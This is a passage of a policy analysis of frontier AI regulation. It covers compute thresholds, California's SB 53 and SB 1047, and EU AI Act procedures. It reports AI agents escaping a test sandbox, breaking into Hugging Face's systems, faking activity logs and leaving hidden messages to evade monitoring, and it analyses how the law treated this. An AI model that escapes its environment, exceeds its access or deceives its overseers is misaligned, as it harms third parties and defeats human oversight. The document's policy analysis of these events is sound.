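The error-cost rule makes the objection clearer. Someone who refuses to regulate a model until it is 90 percent likely to be dangerous is in effect treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss. That might be reasonable for a permanent ban on a very useful model, but it is much harder to defend for a requirement to fill in a form.

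Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing information. One example is a duty to register any model above a compute threshold. If the threshold is badly placed, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, which Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible" compared with the risks.

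They list 15 goals of this kind, including risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025 and the United States only one. They answer the objection that such rules lead to stricter ones by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators to go further.

Their distinction is useful, but process rules can still be burdensome. An outside audit can cost a small company a lot of money, and requiring a risk assessment before release can delay the release. Legislators still have to estimate the burden of each duty, whichever kind of rule imposes it.

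The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani's group didn't ask for a high standard of evidence before requiring registration or incident reports, and Casper and colleagues don't claim that weak evidence is enough for a ban. They disagree more about intermediate duties, such as a delay while testers examine a model.

### Early rules that produce evidence

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier AI. They produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which describes the choice between acting too early and too late as an "evidence dilemma". It recommends rules that generate evidence, including public disclosures, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

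The report counts predictions as evidence, along with observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that one would cause enormous damage. It also uses the history of the internet to argue against waiting. The early designers built networks for a small group of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5 and 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Researchers had known about such weaknesses for years, but by then the weaknesses were part of the internet's basic design and hard to remove.

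Incident reporting fits Collingridge's advice well. It burdens developers mainly when something goes wrong, and the government can change the list of reportable events as it learns. Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow list, because broad ones in other fields have made important reports hard to find among trivial ones. They also warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as has happened with vaccine reactions.

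They also warn that a law can fail if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them, as experience with an earlier AI rule in New York suggests. When a company files nothing, the regulator can't tell whether the company has no covered model or has ignored the law.

California adopted much of this approach in SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, describes the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks what they say. The report discloses that several contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in the subject. One now works at Anthropic, and an adviser works at OpenAI.

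According to the Carnegie report, several previously hypothetical risks were documented in the year after SB 53 passed. It is hard to tell how much of that evidence the law produced, because much of what the public knows about the hacking abilities of recent models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and from the kinds of documents that developers were already publishing before the law existed. The report also says that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models.

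### What early rules can entrench

The Carnegie report acknowledges that acting early is also risky, because a premature response can entrench an ineffective policy. The California report's lesson from the internet, that early design choices are hard to undo, applies to laws too, so an early choice of what to measure may also be hard to undo.

The 10^26 threshold has outlived the executive order that introduced it. Each new law that adopts the number gives companies another reason to plan around it and makes it more awkward for any one state to change it. Bommasani and colleagues advised against using training compute alone, and wanted policymakers to be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the number.

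Reports on the covered models may not show a regulator that the measure is bad. In the screening example, the regulator could study all 200 models above the compute threshold for years without learning about the four dangerous ones below it.

Early rules can also favor companies that are already ahead. Compliance has costs, such as lawyers, auditors and security staff, that don't shrink in proportion to the company. A bill of $5 million is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and 25 percent for one that earns $20 million. Large companies also have more staff to advise regulators on what the tests and reports should contain, and may recommend whatever they already do. The California report warns against burdens that "unfairly support incumbent players".

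Exempting small companies reduces this problem, but the government then learns less about their models. As a compromise, it could ask them only for the information that costs least to provide, such as registration and reports of serious incidents, and require audits only of companies that can afford them. SB 53's lighter tier works similarly, but it applies only above the compute threshold.

Defenders of early action can rightly say that the paperwork from a mistaken reporting rule does little damage and that legislators can correct it later, but legislators can also reuse the rule's threshold for a different duty. After Illinois's audits, a future legislature could attach a licensing requirement to 10^26 operations without new evidence that the danger begins there.

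## California's law and the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. That July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and state officials concluded that the law didn't require OpenAI to report it. The main reason was the law's definition of a reportable incident, though commentators have also pointed to the compute threshold and to the fact that OpenAI hadn't released one of the models.

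### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether those models could cause mass casualties or cripple critical infrastructure. It would also have required yearly outside audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed the bill, and eight of California's representatives in Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

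Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he wanted rules based on empirical evidence and thought smaller models could be just as dangerous. He also warned in his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

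Wiener then wrote SB 53 to carry out the recommendations of Newsom's expert group. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, lists what legislators had cut from the bill to satisfy opponents.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final law | Bearing on the July 2026 breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Required from 2030 | Not required | None, since audits would not have begun |
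| Models covered | Some foundation models below the compute threshold | Only models above 10^26 operations | Matters if OpenAI's models were below it |
| Changing the definitions | Attorney general could redefine the developers covered | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Little, since the power didn't extend to incidents |
| Reportable incidents | Some types counted without actual harm | Three of the four types require actual harm | Could have decided the outcome |
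| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state | The public might have known more about OpenAI's testing |

The committee mentions only "certain categories" of incident, so it is unclear whether loss of control was among the types that were narrowed. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. One change widened the law's definition of a catastrophe. An earlier California State Assembly analysis put the threshold at more than 100 deaths, while the final law sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

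SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped its coverage of models below that threshold. Newsom therefore signed a law with the same focus on very large models that he had criticized in his SB 1047 veto message.

### The breach and the state's answer

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's later complaint, summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. It disclosed the breach on July 16, and five days later OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were responsible.

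SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His wording was easy to misunderstand because the law also has compute and revenue thresholds. At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She may have meant the compute threshold. KQED gave another reason the breach did not have to be reported: the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

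### Did the compute threshold exclude the models?

A developer only has to report incidents involving its "frontier models", so at least one of the two models would need to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. CSIS's count puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 above that threshold, which would make OpenAI a frontier developer. But later OpenAI models aren't necessarily frontier models, because the law counts each model's compute separately.

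In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis, Arnold and Llerena (2026) call both models frontier models but give no compute figure for either. Neither Snow nor the Office of Emergency Services said that the models fell below the compute threshold. The threshold may therefore be a second obstacle to requiring a report, but there is no evidence that the state relied on it.

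If California widened only its definition of an incident, the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations could become the main obstacle to mandatory reporting. Claude models also broke into outside organizations during tests, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If one of those models caused the next breach, SB 53 would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it, even with the broader definition.

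### Does the law cover unreleased models?

SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. The duty to report incidents has no such condition. The law defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", and an incident report must state whether the incident was "associated with internal use of a frontier model", which implies that the duty covers unreleased models. In any case, GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market.

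The law may not fully cover models that are still in training. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take above 10^26 operations. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. If a model escaped after 6 × 10^25 operations, its developer could argue that it wasn't a frontier model yet.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

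SB 53 has four types of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- certain cases in which a frontier model deceives its developer.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but nobody has reported any injuries, so neither the loss-of-control category nor the stolen-weights category applies. The catastrophic-risk category comes closer because it covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach arguably involved both. But the harm has to reach more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model could escape and destroy $900 million of property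 without hurting anyone, and still not fit any of the first three categories.

That leaves deception, which doesn't require any injury but has several conditions that an incident must meet together.

| Statutory words | For covering the breach | Against |
|---|---|---|
| "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Agents faked parts of their activity logs and left secret messages for each other | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
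| "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not whether its models would deceive it | A hacking test without the usual safeguards invites rule-breaking |
| "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Models attacked a real company without anyone telling them to | The damage was small, and the law sets no baseline for an "increase" |

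The evidence of deception is stronger now than when the state gave its answer. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the faked logs and hidden messages in late August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke at the hearing.

KQED's explanation overstates the law's exclusion for evaluations. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking of practice targets. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion.

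They think the last condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases its potential for harm, but a breach with limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. The breach probably did show an increase in risk compared with what OpenAI believed the day before about its control over the models, but it may not have compared with what the company already knew about the models' hacking ability.

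Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI was "arguably" not required to report the breach. They also object that a developer has to know whether an incident involved deception and increased catastrophic risk before it is required to report, although reports are supposed to help answer such questions. If the developer decides against reporting, the state may never learn about the incident.

State officials have also treated the definition as the problem. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to require a report for every cybersecurity problem at an AI company. Newsom later asked for a wider definition that would cover the recent incidents, and California's November report recommended expanding incident reporting.

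According to Arnold and Llerena, the New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident the same way California's does, so they will have the same gap when they take effect in January 2027.

Even a required report would have been short. Under SB 53, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The public can't obtain the reports under California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish combined, anonymized information from them every year starting in 2027.

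### OpenAI's request to amend the law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53's protections to models in training or evaluation. The proposal would require developers to monitor those models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

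The word "could" would allow a developer to act on a near miss instead of waiting for harm. The proposed wording fits the Hugging Face breach well, since the agents got into another company's systems and accessed customers' data. But it would probably leave out an escape that affected only the developer. California's later complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company, which may not have compromised any third party.

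OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who said the new requirements could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often can't absorb compliance costs. Legislators could largely avoid this problem by applying the new duties only to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million.

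### Newsom's order and the November report

California's legislative session was nearly over when OpenAI made its request. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told them to consider at least four:

- independent verification organizations working inside the labs of large frontier developers;
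- independent checks of the safety documents those developers must file;
- a kill switch for frontier models, with continuing tests of whether it works;
- a definition of critical safety incidents that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones.

Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that some of these ideas were in the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom had also just signed SB 813, a separate law that sets up a system for certifying the verification organizations. The order gave the state until May 2027 to publish its criteria for these organizations, so inspections couldn't begin immediately even if the legislature made them compulsory.

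The state's recommendations, released on November 18, go further than the September order. As summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for the state to set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and would cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

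Wider incident reporting would address the gap that the breach exposed, but the other proposals still need rules about which companies they cover. The baseline standards are meant for "all AI companies", which, read literally, would include a two-employee startup. Legislators would have to decide which companies must pay for testing and how much. The cap on self-improvement would need an especially careful definition, because if it applied only when no human was involved, a developer might avoid it by having one engineer approve the finished design.

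### The attorney general's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older and much broader state laws instead of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by the community.

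Under either law, Bonta can sue without proving how much compute OpenAI used or that the breach was a "critical safety incident", but he must prove that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful, unfair, fraudulent or a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards, and broke its own internal policies. The last allegation resembles a claim under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, although a company's internal policies may go beyond its framework.

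Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI told Boone that it had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

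The fines may be a minor part of the case. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could reach a far higher figure by counting each misleading statement, or each person who saw it, as a violation. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

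The investigation also shows how much voluntary disclosure left out. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details about the rest. A lawsuit can eventually force OpenAI to hand over documents, but it took the state months to get even the total. A broader reporting rule could have given the state basic facts about each incident within 15 days of its discovery.

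### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The version the California Legislature passed in 2024 gives this claim some support but doesn't settle the question.

SB 1047's definition of a safety incident fit the breach better than SB 53's does. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's technical controls, and neither had to involve injury or deception. A developer would have had 72 hours to report such an incident to the attorney general. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at Hugging Face didn't demonstrably increase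 that risk, and a developer can now make a similar argument under SB 53.

SB 1047 was also narrower in one respect, because it covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. By Clark's 2024 estimate, a successful run of 10^26 operations cost $69 million. If operations per dollar have grown 1.3-fold a year since then, $100 million would have bought about 2.4 × 10^26 operations in 2026. In that case, SB 53 would have covered a model trained that year with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but SB 1047 would not have unless the state had changed the threshold.

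Wiener is therefore probably right that SB 1047 would have given the state a better argument for demanding a report, if the models met its compute and cost thresholds. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the breach. Its ban on using unreasonably dangerous models exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", so OpenAI could still have run a hacking test. The state would have had to argue that this test was unreasonable.

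Before and during testing, SB 1047 would also have required developers to have cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol that the attorney general could obtain, and the ability to shut a model down. A shutdown ability helps only if someone knows when to use it, and according to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face. An outside auditor might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its tests closely enough. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that mandatory audits and a duty to prevent such incidents could have helped. That is plausible, but nobody can know what an auditor would have found.

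### The case for a narrow law

The simplest defense of SB 53 is that it became law. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with Newsom on a meaningful bill "that he would sign". Without the cuts, California might have had no reporting duty to amend. Newsom's office also argues that SB 53 "was designed to be updated" as threats changed.

Reason Foundation, writing before the breach, praised the law for building rules around demonstrated risks and leaving companies room to experiment, but worried that even SB 53's quarterly risk summaries could become a formality and bury useful information. Bommasani and colleagues had also recommended starting with a narrow list of reportable incidents. OpenAI's 80 incidents make this concern more concrete, because if several companies had to report every time an agent broke a rule during a test, a small state office could spend its time sorting trivial cases.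 In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage incident information.

Defenders can also point out that the public learned about the Hugging Face breach quickly, even though there was no legal duty to disclose it. OpenAI announced its role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, well within the 15 days that SB 53 would have allowed. This is much weaker evidence for relying on companies in general, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and OpenAI had left more than 50 of its other incidents undisclosed.

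The best arguments for a narrow law concern the burden on companies and the state's limited attention, but California could address both and still require reports before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena suggest combined periodic reports for many incidents and, where an early report would interfere with the response, a simple notice followed by details. They would keep narrow categories for more burdensome duties. They point out that under a rule limited to deaths and enormous damage, the government would mostly learn about incidents it would have heard of anyway.

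## How thresholds are revised after enactment

California reviews SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. Section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code limits the review to those definitions, so it can't close the gap in incident reporting that the Hugging Face breach exposed. Legislators have to act separately to change what counts as a critical safety incident or to cover specialized models.

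The EU's rules are quicker to change, at least on paper, because the Commission can act without new legislation.

### California's yearly review

The review has four steps:

1. The Department of Technology gathers evidence and public comments.
2. By January 1 of each year, starting in 2027, it reports to the legislature on whether and how to update the three definitions.
3. If legislators agree, they pass a bill and the governor signs it.
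4. The change normally takes effect on the following January 1.

*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official State of California schedule, lists a report from the department due every January through 2039. Legislators can ignore these reports. Even if the department files the first one on time and legislators act on it in 2027, a new threshold would normally apply only from January 2028, though they could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

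For the first report, the California Department of Technology said it would review only comments submitted before June 1, 2026. Those comments would be at least 19 months old by January 2028. They could not address the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, or Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, all of which came later. The department can still consider these events because the statute requires it to assess recent evidence.

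The statute's criteria of early notice, simplicity and outside verification favor training compute over tests of capability. They don't include how well a definition identifies dangerous models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) did include that criterion in its comments on the draft of the 2025 California report, along with clarity, flexibility and resistance to circumvention. It called compute an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a promising complement, so the department could recommend combining the two.

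The statute also says that "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department could therefore justify raising the threshold to keep up with the largest training runs, or lowering it to cover Anthropic's smaller ones.

A federal law could determine the department's recommendation, which must align with any federal definition consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress set the threshold at 10^25, the department would probably have to recommend the same number, unless the federal law overrode SB 53 altogether.

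### The EU's three procedures

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the provision mentions algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, whereas cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise it.

The Commission makes the change by delegated act:

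1. It drafts the act and consults experts from the member states.
2. It normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
3. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can object within three months, or extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

The European Commission can amend the EU AI Act's thresholds through a delegated act, which takes at least four months from the published draft, or about seven if Parliament or the Council extends the period for objections. The Act sets no time limit for studying the problem and writing the draft. Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, but they can't rewrite it. Either can also revoke the Commission's power, which runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes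 the renewal.

The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act sets no deadline for the decision. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

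The third procedure lets a developer rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can attach arguments that the model is an exception, which the Commission then accepts or rejects, again without a deadline.

Designation and rebuttal both rely heavily on comparisons with the most advanced models, so their results can change even when a model's abilities don't. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute, was one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024. A developer that released an equally capable model in 2026 could easily show that it was far behind the leading models. That would be a good argument for rebutting the presumption, but it wouldn't show that the model was safe.

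The Commission hadn't changed the threshold by late August 2026, when the Center for Data Innovation still gave it as 10^25. A study published by the Commission's science service had recommended 10^26. It is harder to establish whether the Commission has designated any model or accepted any rebuttal. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should become public, but a company's arguments and the Commission's reply may not. There is little evidence yet of how either procedure would work in a disputed case.

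### Procedures compared with the speed of AI

The table shows how far the compute needed for a given ability would fall during each procedure, at two of the yearly rates discussed earlier.

| Procedure | Time | Fall if the yearly rate is threefold | Fall if it is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, from published draft | About 4 months | 31% | 54% |
| The same, with the extension | About 7 months | 47% | 74% |
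| California, from the department's report | 12 months | 67% | 90% |
| California, from the close of comments | 19 months | 82% | 97% |

Suppose California's department correctly reports in January 2027 that a dangerous ability takes 5 × 10^25 operations, and legislators adopt that number as the threshold. When the threshold takes effect a year later, the ability would take only 1.7 × 10^25 operations if the number needed falls threefold a year, or 5 × 10^24 if it falls tenfold. Legislators could allow for the delay by choosing a lower threshold, but the right one is more than three times as high at the slower rate as at the faster one.

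The ability that worries regulators can also change while a threshold is being revised. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated one Critical in September. That interval is about as long as a delegated act takes with the extension. Designating a single model of concern could be much faster than changing the threshold, if the Commission had the evidence ready.

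### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposed a federal law for developers of models that need more than 10^25 operations to train. A government agency would review the coverage criteria at least once a year. Anthropic said the criteria reflected its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, but gave no calculation. It added that the computation needed to train such a model may fall, and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

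Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Safety advocates mostly attacked the bill's limits on the government's power to block a model and its override of state laws. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the compute threshold.

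David Sacks wrote the next day that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he added that leading models were at about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold of 10^25. He argued that the rules would therefore burden developers of less capable models and favor well-funded labs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

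10^27 is plausible for some of the largest models but isn't typical of the frontier. Four days after Sacks's remarks, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were at least ten times smaller by this measure, so a threshold near 10^27 would leave them out.

Setting the threshold well below the compute used for the biggest models also leaves room for progress in efficiency. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^27 operations using only 10^25 after about four years. If it falls tenfold a year, that would take two years. Congress might well need that long to agree on a new number. The disadvantage, as Sacks says, is that the law covers some less capable models in the meantime.

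His point about startups would be strong if compute were the only test. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, Clark's 2024 estimate implies that a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $6 million in 2026 and $2 million in 2030, which many startups could afford.

But Anthropic's framework applies only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup with $20 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget would be exempt however much compute it used. Those amounts are hard to reconcile with "most of Silicon Valley", although established software companies that train their own models could pass the revenue threshold as their AI sales grow.

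Anthropic's proposed framework is more lenient toward small companies than California's SB 53. A developer with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has lighter duties under SB 53, but would have none under Anthropic's proposal. The Great American AI Act draft also adds a revenue threshold to its definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

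Anthropic's statements suggest that the leaked bill includes the same financial condition. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language. But Cimino also said that the draft leaves out some of what Anthropic wants, so these statements don't prove that the condition survived. If it didn't, Sacks's objection to the bill would be much stronger.

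The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Cimino said Anthropic took this threshold directly from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. Mowshowitz thinks the numbers were always a political compromise, and that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach have since strengthened the position of those who want them lower.

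### A definition kept by an agency

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to assign revision to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI would consult companies and develop a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address, along with a process for updating it. The think tank mainly worries that state, federal and European definitions will otherwise diverge further.

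The proposal doesn't specify whether a new definition would bind companies automatically. If Congress had to approve each update, CAISI would be in much the same position as California's Department of Technology. If updates were binding, the law could change within months, but developers might not know whether it covered them until they had tested their finished models.

CAISI could reduce this problem by using capability tests to set a compute threshold. Each year it could test models of different sizes, find the least compute that had produced a dangerous ability, and publish a threshold somewhat below that. Developers would still have a number to plan around. CAISI would also need to test models below the current threshold to find out whether the threshold was too high.

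Revising a threshold competently would take staff, secure computers and access to models that companies may not want to share. LawAI recommends that legislators choose a capable body to update thresholds and give it the information and expertise it needs. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, finds that a separate proposal from OpenAI specifies how to override state laws in far more detail than how to measure models or define thresholds. Most of the institutions the proposal relies on don't exist yet, and policymakers would have to build many of them. Congress could delegate the threshold to an agency that can't revise it competently.

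Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that regulation is often both ineffective and burdensome partly because regulators lack information. A quick revision of the EU's threshold could have gone wrong for this reason. If the Commission had promptly followed the advice to raise it to 10^26, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have lost the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission could have designated them individually, but it would first have needed evidence about each one.

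Frequent changes also make planning harder. Suppose a company starts a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations under a threshold of 10^26, and an agency lowers the threshold to 10^25 halfway through. The company would now need a safety framework and perhaps an outside evaluator. The agency could apply the new threshold only to runs that start at least six months later, but it would give up much of the speed that justified delegation.

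Companies can lobby an agency, and fewer people watch a technical consultation than a legislative vote. An agency that can tighten a threshold quickly can also loosen it quickly. Anthropic's framework would pair agency rulemaking with procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against overly broad discretion. Legislatures are open to pressure too. California's legislature dropped a provision from an earlier version of SB 53 that would have let the attorney general redefine which developers the bill covers, as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents.

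The leaked draft shows the risks of delegating too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state frontier AI laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI argues that a law overriding the states should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time". Cimino said that Anthropic would revise the draft to give states a larger role, including in setting standards for evaluators.

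A rigid law doesn't necessarily protect companies from government discretion. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable through an export control directive, without any frontier AI statute. Mowshowitz calls that approach "terrible" and ad hoc. He would prefer a formal power to block models, with companies able to challenge a block quickly in court. Congress could limit an agency's power over the threshold in a similar way. For example, it could let the agency choose any number between 10^24 and 10^27, but require published evidence for each change and a vote to go outside that range.

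## Triggers other than training compute

Legislators who don't want to keep revising a compute threshold could look at something else: how much a developer spends, how its model compares with the best ones, or how people use it. Compute's main advantage is that a developer can count it before there is a model to test, so a replacement has to track danger better without giving up too much of that convenience. Five questions help to compare the options:

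- Does the trigger track the risk?
- Can a developer know in advance that the law will apply?
- Can outsiders check?
- Can a company game it?
- Whom does it burden?

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover companies instead of models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

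They argue that some dangers come from the company rather than from any one model. A spy could steal an algorithm that lets a hostile government build powerful models, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a highly capable agent that has no secret information about pathogens might work with a much weaker model that does, and a rule that assesses each model separately could miss the weaker one.

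Their main comparison is with banking. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. American law therefore regulates many financial firms by size, but drugs one at a time.

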